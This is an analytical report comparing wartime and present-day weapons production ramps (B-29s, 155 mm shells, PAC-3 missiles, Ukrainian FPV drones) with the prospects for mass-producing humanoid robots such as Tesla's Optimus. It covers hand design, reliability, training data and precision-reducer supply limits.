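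Aircraft factories kept making what General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020) calls a "semi-frozen design", while separate workshops called modification centres made changes until the factories could introduce them without stopping the line. The Air Forces turned to airlines for some of this work because the airlines already had hangars and skilled mechanics. According to the Minnesota Historical Society, Northwest Airlines ran a centre for B-24s in St. Paul from May 1942, where workers turned bombers into tankers and photographic aircraft.

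Early B-17G bombers had the same tail gun position as aircraft built in 1941. A modification centre at Cheyenne, Wyoming, fitted a better one, which the factories then adopted. Vintage Aviation News' *Setting the Record Straight* notes that most B-17Gs received it at the factory, although people still call it the Cheyenne tail.

The production figures don't show the rework and delays at the centres. Workers there sometimes removed parts that factory workers had just installed, and an aircraft counted as delivered while it waited for the work. This was tolerable for the B-17, which could already fly and fight when it left the factory. But the centres had to complete the early B-29s, and could not keep up. A count of humanoids leaving a factory could mislead in the same way if many of them still needed new hands or joints before anyone could use them.

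Robot makers could copy the better version of this arrangement. A factory could build one standard body in large numbers, and workshops near customers could fit the grippers and sensors for each job. This would work only if the shared parts, such as the main joints and power supply, were already reliable.

### How much delay did immaturity add?

The closest comparison is between Willow Run's B-24s and the B-29s, because the government ordered both in the spring of 1941. By the end of 1943, Willow Run had delivered 1,315 bombers, while the B-29 plants together had delivered fewer than 100. In 1944 the B-29 plants delivered more than 1,100, close to Willow Run's output in 1943, so the newer design was about a year behind.

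Comparing the B-29 with the borrowed designs suggests that immaturity caused a somewhat longer delay. The Liberty ship and Packard's Merlin each reached large-scale output about two years after the decision to build them, while the B-29 took about three and a half. But building a ship or an engine is different from building a heavy bomber, and Willow Run took three years even with a proven aircraft. It seems reasonable to attribute roughly 12 to 18 months of the B-29's delay, and much of the repair work that followed, to its immature design.

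Even that range depends on more than whether the design was finished. A B-29 was about twice as heavy as a B-24 and far more expensive, so it would have taken longer to build even if Boeing had finished the design in 1940. Four plants assembled B-29s, though, while the comparison includes only one B-24 plant. The B-29's exceptional priority also probably hid some of the effects of rushing it, by drawing people and parts from other programmes.

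Five cases also can't show how often a rushed design succeeds. All five products eventually worked and became famous, which is why their dates are easy to find. The government also paid for many aircraft and engines that never reached volume production, such as Chrysler's engine. No one in 1941 could have known that the B-29 would succeed. A fair estimate of the delay would have to include the failed designs and treat their delays as infinite.

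If humanoid output multiplied by 2.8 a year, the rate Denain and Rivière give for American fighters, a one-year delay would reduce output at any later date by almost two-thirds. Robot makers might do better than Boeing, because they can test thousands of cheap machines and don't risk a crew each time one fails. But engineers could solve the B-29's problems within a year or two while the factories kept running, and that may not be true of the problems with robot hands.

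## How fast does weapons output grow today without wartime conditions?

Since 2022 American officials have tried to raise output of several weapons at once. They have had urgent reasons and a lot of money, but no mass unemployment, no halt to car production and nothing like the War Production Board. The clearest test is the 155 mm artillery shell, a steel body filled with explosive that American factories have made for decades.

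### The 155 mm shell

After Russia invaded Ukraine, the US Army aimed to raise shell output from about 14,000 a month to 100,000 by October 2025. This required output to almost double each year for three years, about the average growth rate of American military aircraft production from 1940 to 1944. By March 2026, output had reached only 36,000 a month, growing roughly 30% a year. Denain and Rivière's multiplier of 1.7 is higher, perhaps because it includes European manufacturers.

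The American figures come from the Pentagon's own watchdog, in the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026). (The administration now calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) One set of factories forges the steel bodies, and another fills them with explosive and packs them. The Inspector General identified the bodies as the main limit on reaching 100,000. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the position at each plant:

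| Plant making shell bodies | Planned monthly output | Output in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mesquite, Texas (new) | 30,000 | 0 |
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |

These plants made about 46,000 bodies a month, 10,000 more than the number of finished shells, so filling may also have held up production. The Army had missed its target for that step as well. It expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but it won't have that many bodies. The three older plants will make 71,000 a month if they reach their targets. The Army hopes to get another 20,000 from Mesquite and 9,000 from new sources by December 2028, which would bring the total to 100,000, more than three years late.

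### The Mesquite plant

The Army gave General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems the Mesquite work in November 2022 by adding the new factory to the company's Scranton contract, without inviting other bids. The company had made shell bodies at Scranton for 20 years.

To save time, the company bought equipment designed for an older shell, the M107, and planned to adapt it for the M795, which is slightly longer and heavier. Military Times dates the M107 to 1958. Nobody had shown that the equipment could meet American specifications. Altman (2026) reports in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* that Army officials accepted the risk because the equipment was available and they expected adapting it to be quicker than obtaining a new M795 line. They called the project "high-risk, high-reward".

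General Dynamics began missing milestones within seven months. The factory opened in May 2024, but by March 2026 the Army had spent $469 million on it without getting one acceptable shell body. The Army stopped work there in August 2025 and extended the stoppage through April 2026. General Dynamics has since agreed to replace the equipment and to put in its own money, about $200 million according to a Bloomberg report that Altman cites. The Army now wants two production lines instead of three, and expects them to supply mainly foreign buyers.

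This was a small conversion between two products far more alike than a car and a robot. The M795 shell had been in service for more than 20 years, so its design was mature, but the method of making it on M107 equipment was new. A car company that adapts its existing machines to make robot parts would take the same kind of risk with each machine.

One failed factory doesn't show that conversions usually fail, and the equipment may not have been the only problem. The Inspector General redacted the technical details. Scranton officials also complained about the same contractor's maintenance and slow responses there, although the Army's contracting office said nobody had raised concerns with it about the Mesquite award.

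The government took on the financial risk, as it had in the Second World War. Wartime officials also paid for factories that produced almost nothing, but they funded so many that the others could make up the shortfall. The Army, by contrast, assigned 30% of its target to one unproven factory.

### Missile agreements that run to 2030

Guided missiles take much longer to make than shells. A single missile can take two years to assemble, and testing parts from a new supplier can take months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Mint's *Pentagon pushes to double missile production for potential China conflict*. Companies also wait for contracts before they expand, because missiles have few other buyers.

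In 2026 the Pentagon tried to give missile makers more confidence through framework agreements. In each one, it states how many missiles it intends to buy over up to seven years, and the company agrees to invest in capacity. *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, sets out the main targets. Lockheed Martin is to raise capacity for the PAC-3 MSE, the interceptor fired by the Patriot air defence system, from about 600 a year to 2,000 by 2030. That is growth of about 35% a year from 2026, close to what the Army achieved with shells. Capacity for THAAD, a larger interceptor, is to rise from 96 a year to 400.

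The long gap between order and delivery makes it difficult to raise output faster. In its budget documents, the Pentagon projects 34 months from contract to first delivery for the Tomahawk cruise missile, so missiles ordered in August 2026 would start to arrive in about June 2029.

A framework agreement also depends on Congress to provide the money and on the Pentagon to then sign contracts. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for 3,203 PAC-3 interceptors, but 92% of them depended on a separate $350 billion spending bill. According to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Needs Overarching Munitions Plan, GAO Says*, the chair of the House Armed Services Committee has said that the full bill won't pass and has suggested a smaller one of around $100 billion.

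Even routine Pentagon budgets usually arrive late. The Pentagon had to operate on temporary funding for part of 37 of the last 49 fiscal years, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO notes that temporary funding limits increases in munitions production.

Companies have nevertheless begun to invest. Publicly traded firms with framework agreements reported 31% more capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, though some of that was for civilian work. In July Lockheed received a PAC-3 contract worth up to $58.6 billion, mostly under terms that let work start before the two sides agree on a price. American officials used a similar method in August 1940 to get aircraft makers started.

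Cheaper missiles have much shorter schedules. Anduril, a young defence company, signed an agreement in May 2026 and expects to deliver its first 1,000 ground-launched Barracuda-500M cruise missiles in 2027. It has the same customer, budget process and labour market as Lockheed. Makers of the cheaper weapons even carry more of the cost risk, because their contracts have mostly been at fixed prices. This suggests that the product explains much of the difference in speed. But these are planned schedules, and Anduril could miss its dates, as the Army did at Mesquite.

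### No overall munitions plan

In November 2026 the GAO reported that the Pentagon had no overarching plan linking munitions production and funding to what the armed forces need. This was the public version of a classified report from September.

The Pentagon's working groups for raising production had no power to make decisions, according to a Ukrainian account of the report, Інше ТВ's *Пентагон за Ґегсета не здатний до комплексного планування і ефективного використання мільярдів* (2026). No single office was responsible for refilling the stockpiles. El Español's *La guerra con Irán agrava el déficit de munición de EEUU* (2026) adds that the Munitions Acceleration Council, one of the bodies meant to speed up missile production, still lacked a formal charter.

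For example, the Army had expanded production of the 155 mm shell in response to shortages, which aid to Ukraine and other partners had worsened, but had not based the expansion on the Pentagon's total needs. The auditors warned that the Pentagon could pay for too many of some weapons while others remained scarce. It had also failed to check its central stock records regularly against those of the armed services, so even a good plan might have started from wrong numbers. The Pentagon accepted three of the four recommendations, including those for the plan and an office to carry it out, and partly accepted the fourth.

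The lack of a plan probably did not slow shell production much. With a plan, the Army might have bought fewer filling lines until it had more shell bodies to fill, but the Mesquite equipment still would not have worked. This fits the wartime evidence, in which most of the growth in munitions output came before the Controlled Materials Plan. The lack of a plan could do more harm if several expanding programmes ran short of the same part. For example, missile makers could all have new factories and still be waiting for rocket motors.

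### The Pentagon's talks with GM and Ford

Senior defence officials also turned to car makers, as William Knudsen had in 1940, and held preliminary talks with the heads of Ford and General Motors about making weapons and other supplies, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Urges Ford Motor Company to Build Weapons*. They asked whether the companies could switch to defence work quickly and what would get in the way. The talks began before the 2026 war with Iran and became public that April, when nobody had signed anything.

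The first concrete result was a contract, agreed on 6 August, for GM's defence subsidiary to make housings for PAC-3 interceptors. The subsidiary delivered the first batch 22 days later. Lockheed Martin says such components can take months or years to produce. But the two companies had announced their partnership in June, so they may have done some of the preparation before the contract. Neither has given the size of the batch. The delivery shows that a car company can cast and machine a missile part to specification, but not how quickly it could supply thousands.

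In late November the Wall Street Journal reported further talks, this time about drones. The Pentagon wants GM, Ford and the parts maker Magna to supply drone companies with motors, sensors and actuators (the devices that move a machine's parts). NDTV Profit's *Detroit Goes To War?* says no production agreements had been finalised. Ford, which has generally avoided making weapons, confirmed on 24 November that it had discussed supplying military vehicles and other defence products (Gomes, 2026, *Ford in talks with the Pentagon to supply military vehicles*).

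The main reported obstacle is that small expendable drones earn so little per unit that car makers fear losing money on them. According to Newsbomb's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Journal's report, executives also worry that the Pentagon's demand will fluctuate, that Congress approves money only a year at a time, and that making weapons could damage their reputation. An official helping to set up the programme said companies had to be offered enough money to justify converting a factory. Until recently, the Pentagon was developing one-way attack drones through six separate processes, with different specifications for each unit. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth is now combining drone purchases under one command to make the orders larger.

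The Pentagon estimates that the market for military drones could reach $20–30 billion a year. Asianet Newsable's *Pentagon Reportedly Taps GM, Ford To Strengthen Drone Production*, citing the Financial Times, reports that GM hopes to raise its defence revenue to more than $2 billion over the next few years. That would be about 1% of its sales. As long as GM can sell pickup trucks, drone motors have to earn as much per square foot of factory floor as trucks would. In 1942 the government removed the more profitable alternative by banning new cars.

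Smaller suppliers may have more reason to switch. Aster, a Japanese company that earned most of its money from Toyota parts, now makes electric motors for Anduril's drones. Defence has grown to 10% of Aster's revenue since the company entered the sector in 2025, according to Journal de l'Économie's *Le Pentagone discuterait avec GM et Ford* (2026).

The car makers' hesitation over drones is weak evidence about robots. Low profit would not be an obstacle if humanoids earned anything like the margins Todd expects, though companies building the first robot factories would still worry about whether orders would last.

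### Ukraine's small drones

Ukraine increased drone production much faster than the United States increased shell production. Officials have given figures of 300,000 to 800,000 drones for 2023 and about 2.2 million for 2024, so output grew about threefold to sevenfold in a year. These are government claims that mix different types of drone, and outsiders cannot easily check them. But even threefold growth is close to the fastest one-year growth in American military aircraft production during the Second World War.

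Ukraine was fighting for its survival with all the urgency of the 1940s, but it did not begin by converting large factories. Volunteers and small firms assembled many of the early FPV drones in workshops, garages and flats, and charities and individual army units bought them. The state later became the main customer. In 2023 it let drone makers earn up to 25% profit on its contracts and removed import taxes on parts.

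The simple design of FPV drones made this possible. Each is a light frame with four motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a few circuit boards, and soldiers attach an explosive to it. A beginner can learn to assemble one in days with a soldering iron, so a new workshop doesn't need presses or experienced toolmakers.

Most of the parts came from China, where factories already made them in huge numbers for hobbyists and camera drones. So Ukraine could multiply its final assembly without first building an industry to make motors and cameras. That may be why Denain and Rivière's multiplier for FPV drones worldwide is 1.32, far below the growth inside Ukraine. Relying on China was also a weakness, because its export controls made some parts harder to get.

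Buyers also accepted high failure rates. FPV drones fly one attack each, and by most estimates more than half fail to hit their target, often because of jamming. Each costs a few hundred dollars, so an army can send another. Makers could sell a flawed version, learn from soldiers what was wrong with it and change the next batch, without the long testing that missiles go through.

Finally, hundreds of companies made the drones. If one chose a bad radio or went bankrupt, the others carried on, whereas the Army lost 30% of its planned shell bodies when Mesquite failed. The drawback was a confusing variety of drones that differed in quality and did not always work with the same equipment.

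The United States has not matched Ukraine's growth through spending alone. Under its $1.1 billion Drone Dominance Program, it plans to field about 340,000 small drones by the end of 2027, a fraction of the number Ukraine says it made in 2024. Demand is less urgent in peacetime. The Pentagon also wants to avoid Chinese parts, so American makers cannot use the supply that made Ukraine's growth possible.

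Robot makers could copy some of this. Batteries, cameras and computer chips are already available in large numbers, and China's many humanoid companies could try different designs. But these companies would all need reducers, and they can't tolerate as much failure, because a robot has to keep working. If a humanoid wore out after a month, makers would have to build twelve a year to keep one in use.

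### Comparing the cases

| Case | Spare labour | Halted civilian output | State took on risk | Central command | Mature design | Annual production multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft, 1940–44 | At first | From 1942 | Yes | Strong from 1942 | Varied | 2.0 on average |
| US 155 mm shells, 2022–26 | Little | No | Yes | Weak | Shell yes, Mesquite process no | About 1.3 |
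| PAC-3 interceptors, 2026–30 (planned) | Little | No | Partly | Weak | Yes | About 1.35 |
| Ukrainian small drones, 2023–24 | Some | No | Partly | Weak at first | Parts yes, whole drone kept changing | 3 to 7 (official claims) |

If the Ukrainian figures are roughly right, output of a simple product can grow very quickly without a halt to civilian production or strong central command. The shell programme shows that public money and a proven product do not guarantee fast growth.

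The shell and missile rows lack several wartime conditions at once, so the table can't show which of them would have sped up American growth, and perhaps none would have. If Mesquite and Scranton had met their targets, the four plants would have been making about 96,000 shell bodies a month, close to the Army's goal, without idle workers, a ban on cars or an overall plan. The Army would still have needed enough capacity to fill the shells.

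The five columns leave out other differences between the cases. Ukraine's drone industry started from almost nothing, which inflates its multiplier, and a small drone is far simpler than a bomber or an interceptor.

The United States was not mobilising fully either. In 2025 Congress provided an extra $25 billion for munitions over five years, or about $5 billion a year. That is less than 0.2% of American manufacturing output, whereas munitions made up about 40% in 1944. A government that put a share of its industry similar to the 1944 level into robots could expect to do better than the shell programme. How much better would depend partly on whether a useful humanoid is more like an FPV drone, which a workshop can assemble from parts already on sale, or a missile, whose makers must test each new supplier's parts for months.

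## How settled is the design of a general-purpose robot?

The clearest modern example of a robot line replacing a car line is at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, where Tesla cleared the old line and installed most of the new one in less than six months. Designing the robot, a humanoid called Optimus, is taking longer because engineers are still changing its hands, gears and software.

### The conversion at Fremont

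In January 2026 Tesla announced that it would stop making the Model S and Model X, which it built only at Fremont. The factory's Model 3 and Model Y lines kept running, according to the City of Fremont's *Fremont Tesla Factory Chosen as Location for Optimus Manufacturing Line* (2026). The last Model S and Model X came off the line in early May, and workers cleared the space in 46 days, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*.

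Elon Musk said on Tesla's third-quarter earnings call on 21 October that the company had installed the "vast majority" of a line able to make a million robots a year (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026). Tesla made nearly all of the equipment itself, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026), so it had probably started work on some of it before it finished the last cars.

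The planned capacity supports Todd's estimate. Tesla used to rate the Model S and Model X line at 100,000 cars a year. Making a million robots a year in roughly the same space would mean ten times as many robots as cars, which is about the density Todd's figure requires before he allows for waste. But the line may make fewer robots than planned, and suppliers will do some of the work elsewhere.

Musk expects it to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach the full rate of about 20,000 robots a week. Lambert (2026) repeats earlier weekly figures from the news site The Information in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*.

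| Period | Optimus robots per week |
|---|---|
| April to June 2026 | A few dozen |
| August 2026 | Several hundred |
| End of 2026 (managers' aim) | More than 1,000 |
| End of 2027 or later (Musk's aim) | About 20,000 |

Going from 1,000 robots a week to 20,000 a week in a year would be a twentyfold rise, far faster than any industry in Epoch's table grew. A single new plant can grow that fast. Willow Run's deliveries rose 54-fold in 1943, but Ford was copying a bomber that was already flying.

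Tesla has also missed its robot targets before. It aimed to build 5,000 in 2025. Sherwood News' *Tesla's mission critical Optimus project is reportedly falling behind*, citing another report from The Information, reported that Tesla had so far made only hundreds, many without hands or forearms.

In its third-quarter update, Tesla described the robots from the new line as its first "production-quality bots". Tesla said in a post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026), that they proved the manufacturing process was "suitable for a commercial product". Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) notes that Tesla has not published how many it has made.

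Lambert relays a less flattering account from The Information, which says Tesla uses most of the robots for testing, training and collecting data. The few at work in its factories do preprogrammed tasks in supervised areas, and Tesla does not plan to sell the current version, V3. Both accounts can be true, because a factory can build a robot consistently before the robot is good enough to sell.

Tesla expects to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027. At the annual meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk again said he expected a useful robot, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027 (summarised in MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage*, 2026).

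Tesla (2026) warned investors on its second-quarter call that Optimus would be the hardest product it had ever tried to scale. Musk said this was because everything on the robot was new. An electric car could use wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing suppliers. According to the Russian report *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), the company still has about 10,000 components and production details to debug.

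Tesla may have made its Optimus production line easier to change than Ford's line at Willow Run, where hard steel dies made each modification expensive. BASENOR's *Tesla's First Optimus Production Line Has Landed* (2026), a post by a seller of Tesla accessories, says a Tesla vice president described the line as modular and able to adapt as the robot changes. If so, Tesla can install the line before settling the robot's design. It would still have to scrap parts that no longer fit and fix or retire robots it had already built.

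### Why hands are hard

On the October call, an analyst asked which parts of the design were still changing. A Tesla engineer said the hand was one of the hardest parts, along with custom gears that might not be reliable enough (Lambert 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

The first difficulty is finding space for the actuators that drive each of the hand's movements. DIGITIMES describes a version of the Optimus hand with 22 degrees of freedom, or independent movements, with four in each of the five fingers and two in the wrist. Denain and Rivière say the current hand has roughly 50 actuators. That is more than twice the number of movements, so the figure may cover both hands.

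A motor small enough to fit in a finger produces little turning force, so it needs gears that greatly reduce its speed to increase that force. The tiny gear teeth then carry heavy loads, and the motor has little surface area for shedding heat. Designers can fit bigger motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables, much as human muscles pull on tendons. But the cables stretch and wear, and the forearm becomes crowded.

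A robot's hand also needs touch sensors, because cameras can't see the underside of a cup in a closed hand or tell whether the cup is starting to slip. But these sensors have to sit at or just under the surface that rubs against everything the robot handles, and their wiring has to cross joints that bend thousands of times a day.

The surface of a robot's hand has to be soft enough to hold a delicate object without breaking it, yet tough enough for constant use. Musk pointed out that a robot's skin, unlike human skin, cannot repair itself. A robot could wear replaceable gloves. Plain rubber gloves are cheap, but gloves with sensors cost more, and the hand may need recalibrating each time they are changed.

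### How long a robot lasts

Engineers usually measure reliability as mean time between failures, the total hours machines run divided by the number of times they break down. If 100 robots run for 200 hours each and break down 40 times in total, the mean time between failures is 500 hours. A site with 1,000 such robots, each working 20 hours a day, would need 40 repairs a day. If the mean time between failures were 10,000 hours, the site would need two repairs a day.

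The more small parts a robot has, the harder it is to make it run for long between failures. Suppose a robot's two hands have 50 actuators between them, each fails at random once in 50,000 hours on average, and the robot needs all of them. The hands will then fail about every 1,000 hours, or every six weeks of continuous work. For the hands to fail only once a year, each actuator would have to last 50 years on average. Real gears wear out more predictably than this example assumes, so a maintenance crew could replace many of them before they broke, but it would still have to stop the robot each time.

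Makers of industrial robot arms advertise tens of thousands of hours between failures. Humanoid makers publish much less about reliability. On the October call, Musk said Tesla still had to make sure that Optimus didn't wear out after a month of use, or about 700 hours if it runs around the clock, but he gave no measured failure rate. XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, said in 2025 that a robot hand lasted about a month when the Chinese car maker used it to tighten screws.

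The American start-up Figure has released some of the most detailed numbers. It reported in November 2025 that its robots had run for about 1,250 hours over 11 months at a BMW factory in South Carolina, loading more than 90,000 metal parts for welding. The forearm failed most often, because the company had packed so many moving parts and cables into it. The 1,250 hours are total running time, equal to 52 days of continuous work, so they don't show how often the robots broke down.

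The problems extend beyond the hands and forearms. In 2025 DIGITIMES listed overheating joint motors, short-lived transmissions and weak batteries among the faults of Optimus robots at the time. Tesla may have fixed some of these since. A leg failure is particularly troublesome because a robot without wheels falls over. Musk told investors in July that people would have to carry the 70 kg machine out "like a body".

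### What a robot has to learn

An artillery shell works if the factory makes it to specification, but a humanoid made perfectly to specification is of little use until its software can do a job. Depending on that software, the same body could be worth almost nothing or several workers' wages.

In July Musk said that no humanoid could yet do general tasks and that impressive demonstrations were preprogrammed or remotely controlled. He has an interest in dismissing his rivals, but The Information's report suggests that Optimus couldn't do general tasks either. In October he said that Tesla was still working on problems with the basic structure of the AI software, which could be harder to fix than a lack of practice.

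Tesla executive Ashok Elluswamy said that the Optimus robot would learn from the company's factory workers, internet videos and a smaller number of high-quality demonstrations. Its human shape is meant to make these examples easier to copy. Tesla then wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise in its "Optimus Academy", learning from their successes and failures. Tesla needs the Academy because it has millions of cars sending back driving data but no comparable fleet of robots.

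Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, thinks that learning from video will not produce human-like dexterity. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors and that video records none of what they sense. He cites an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match, although she could see it clearly. Brooks also argues that the successes of machine learning in speech, images and text relied on decades of work on how to capture and represent that data, and that nobody has done the same for touch.

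Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more concerned about the quantity of data. In *Good Old-Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000-Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Robots have far less data to learn from. Simulation works well for walking but poorly for handling objects, since it is hard to model how things bend, stick and slip. A person can create examples by steering a robot by remote control, but eight hours of work produces only eight hours of data. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots reliable at a narrow job, selling them, and collecting data while they work.

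Both men have a commercial interest in this view. Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and Goldberg co-founded a company that sells parcel-sorting machines of the kind he recommends. But their arguments can be judged without trusting either man, and later work in robot learning provides some evidence on each.

In November 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence reported that a robot had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours. Its method let robots learn from their own attempts and from human corrections, and more than doubled their output on some of the hardest tasks. In April 2026 another start-up, Generalist AI, reported that its model had succeeded about 99% of the time on several simple tasks, after training on about an hour of robot data for each. The company had first trained the model on roughly half a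 million hours of other physical data, much of it from people wearing sensing devices on their hands.

These results count against a strong reading of Brooks, because the robots used simple grippers without anything like a human sense of touch. They also make Goldberg's gap look less daunting, since half a million hours is only 57 years. But the companies chose the tasks and reported the results themselves. Even a 99% success rate is not very reliable by factory standards, because a robot that does one task a minute would still fail about five times in an eight-hour shift.

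Tesla's Academy would answer part of Brooks's objection, because a robot with touch sensors can record what it feels as it practises. If 10,000 robots practised there without stopping, they would take ten years to gather 100,000 years of experience; 20,000 robots would take five years, and a million would take about five weeks. Goldberg's figure is only a comparison with reading, so nobody knows how much practice is enough, and thousands of robots repeating the same task would add little.

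The arithmetic gives a reason to build robots before they are ready. Unlike an unfinished B-29, which was mostly a burden, an unfinished robot can help to finish the design by practising. But someone has to pay for a million robots that cannot yet earn money, and their hands have to last long enough for them to practise.

### Grippers, wheels and fewer joints

A robot maker could avoid some of these problems by building a simpler machine. Very dexterous hands could multiply the number of reducers a robot needs by three or more. Denain and Rivière point out that logistics, warehousing and light manufacturing, where they expect demand first, do not require full hand dexterity, and that better software has often made up for simple hardware.

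Boston Dynamics has given its Atlas humanoid a hand with three fingers and seven actuators. If a robot had two of these hands and the same hypothetical actuators as before, the time between failures would rise from 1,000 hours to about 3,600. Agility's Digit has even simpler grippers, and by November 2025 it had moved more than 100,000 plastic totes at a warehouse in Georgia. Replacing legs with wheels would remove many joints and most of the risk of falling, but the robot could no longer handle stairs or rough ground. Brooks expects machines with wheels and grippers to win, and thinks people will still call them humanoids.

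This is a good reply to the claim that mass production must wait for a human-like hand, but it gives less support to Todd's figure of a billion. A robot that can lift totes but can't connect a cable or thread a bolt can do only some manual jobs, so demand for it would run out sooner. Cotra's self-sufficient AI would need something that can repair power stations, chip factories and the robots themselves. AI systems could redesign some of that equipment to suit grippers, or use several kinds of specialised robot, but existing plants contain many fasteners and connectors made for human fingers.

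Simple robots could therefore reach large-scale production years before dexterous ones. The number of simple robots produced would be a poor guide to how soon machines could do without people. For example, most of the robots in a forecast of ten million "humanoids" might only be able to carry boxes.

### Improving robots after delivery

A robot maker can give every robot new skills overnight by updating its software, which wartime factories could not do for bombers that had already left. It can therefore build bodies while programmers are still working on what the bodies will do. If the software suddenly became much better, idle robots could become useful within days.

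Software updates are probably the biggest advantage that robots have over wartime weapons, and they support Cotra's suspicion that today's robot bodies could do more with better software. An update helps only if the body already has the strength, sensors and computing power that the new software requires. It can reduce wear by making a hand move more gently, but it can't add touch sensors or replace a worn gear.

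Tesla's cars show what can go wrong. For years Tesla sold cars with a computer called Hardware 3 and promised that software would make them drive themselves. In 2025 Musk conceded that the company would have to upgrade that computer for owners who had paid for the feature. MarketBeat reports that at the December 2026 meeting he agreed to let these owners transfer the software to a newer car and get a discount on that car.

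Optimus could have the same problem. Tesla plans to put its new AI5 chip in the robot around April 2027, and 凤凰网 reports that the chip has about ten times the computing power of the current AI4. Robots built before then may be unable to run the software that eventually makes Optimus useful, unless their computers are easy to swap.

### What a maker could freeze now

A company does not have to freeze the whole robot at once. It could order tools for the settled parts and leave the others open, provided that it fixes how they connect. On the evidence so far, a reasonable division would be:

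| Part | Freeze now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frame, outer shell and cameras | Yes | Familiar technology, little affected by changes to the hand |
| Battery | Fix its space and connector, not the cells | Endurance was a weakness in 2025, and better cells would help |
| Hip, knee, shoulder and elbow joints | Only after long endurance tests | Motors overheated and transmissions wore out in 2025 |
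| Computer | Fix its mounting and power supply, not the chip | A much faster chip is due in 2027 |
| Simple gripper | Yes, for carrying and sorting | Already does paid work |
| Five-fingered hand, finger gears and skin | No | Tesla is still changing the hand, and durability is unproven |
| Software | No need | The maker can update it after delivery |

Tesla seems to have partly settled the design of its Optimus robot. Teslarati reports that in September the company certified three suppliers, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, to mass-produce Optimus components, which suggests that some parts are stable enough to justify tooling. The large joints are the most important undecided parts, because they use the scarce reducers and a gear maker cannot equip a factory for a joint that may change size.

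A standard wrist would let a company build bodies now and add better hands later. But the hand is among the most expensive parts of a dexterous humanoid, and nobody can order the final version yet. For now, a company that wants to ship in volume must either fit grippers and sell to a narrower market, or store bodies without hands, as Tesla was doing in 2025.

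## What else must be in place before a robot does useful work?

A company with a settled robot design still needs a factory, precision gears and motor magnets. Its customers then have to fit each robot into a workplace, satisfy safety assessors and keep the robot running. Factory output can therefore rise well before robots do much work.

### Building or refitting a factory

Denain and Rivière base their fast Chinese build time of 6 to 9 months partly on Tesla's Shanghai plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in 8 months. Chinese factories more often take 10 to 12 months, and most Western ones take two years or more. Besides putting up the building, the company has to install precision equipment, prove that it works and teach people to run it.

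An American car plant can refit in 6 to 10 months because it keeps its building and usually its workforce. A robot maker would probably replace most of the body presses, welding lines and paint ovens with assembly stations and rigs for testing and calibrating joints. The refitted plant still has to buy its gears and magnets from suppliers.

According to TechRadar's *UBTech reveals world-first robot factory*, the robot maker UBTech rates its new 14,000-square-metre plant in China at 10,000 humanoids a year, or about 0.07 per square foot, compared with the 0.09 that Denain and Rivière assume. UBTech also claims that the plant can finish a robot every ten minutes. At that pace, 10,000 robots would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year of single shifts. If it could get the parts, the plant could make about 50,000 a year by running day and night, nearly four times the output per square foot that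 Denain and Rivière assume.

### Why reducers run out first

Most robot parts are plentiful. Building a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the world's camera output, and factories already make tens of billions of bearings. Precision reducers are much scarcer, and a typical humanoid has 20 to 40 of them.

The fairly simple humanoid in Denain and Rivière's estimate needs 6 planetary reducers, which suit load-bearing joints such as the thighs, and 4 cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for at most 500,000 humanoids a year. Building that many would take every unit, leaving none for the factory machines that use them now.

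If reducer output grew, other parts would soon run short. Current output of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure force and position at the joints, would be enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year. Current output of planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into straight-line motion, would be enough for 1.5 million. Denain and Rivière think these figures are probably too low, because few makers publish their output.

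Reducer production can grow because it doesn't require the clean rooms of a chip factory. Denain and Rivière expect it to grow fourfold by 2030, which they estimate would support roughly 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They estimate that 10- to 30-fold growth after a demand shock would support 5 to 15 million.

One scenario combines these limits with factory construction times and assumes that demand jumps at the end of 2027. In it, companies spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves about two years of fast production.

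| Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | How likely after the shock | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable | About four times today's reducer output |
| 5–10 million | Plausible | Aggressive expansion by gear makers and several waves of factories finished on time |
| More than 15 million | Only if things go unusually well | Even more reducers, and probably simple hands |

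Ten million a year is 1% of Todd's billion. His estimate counts the capacity of car factories, whereas this one also counts the gears.

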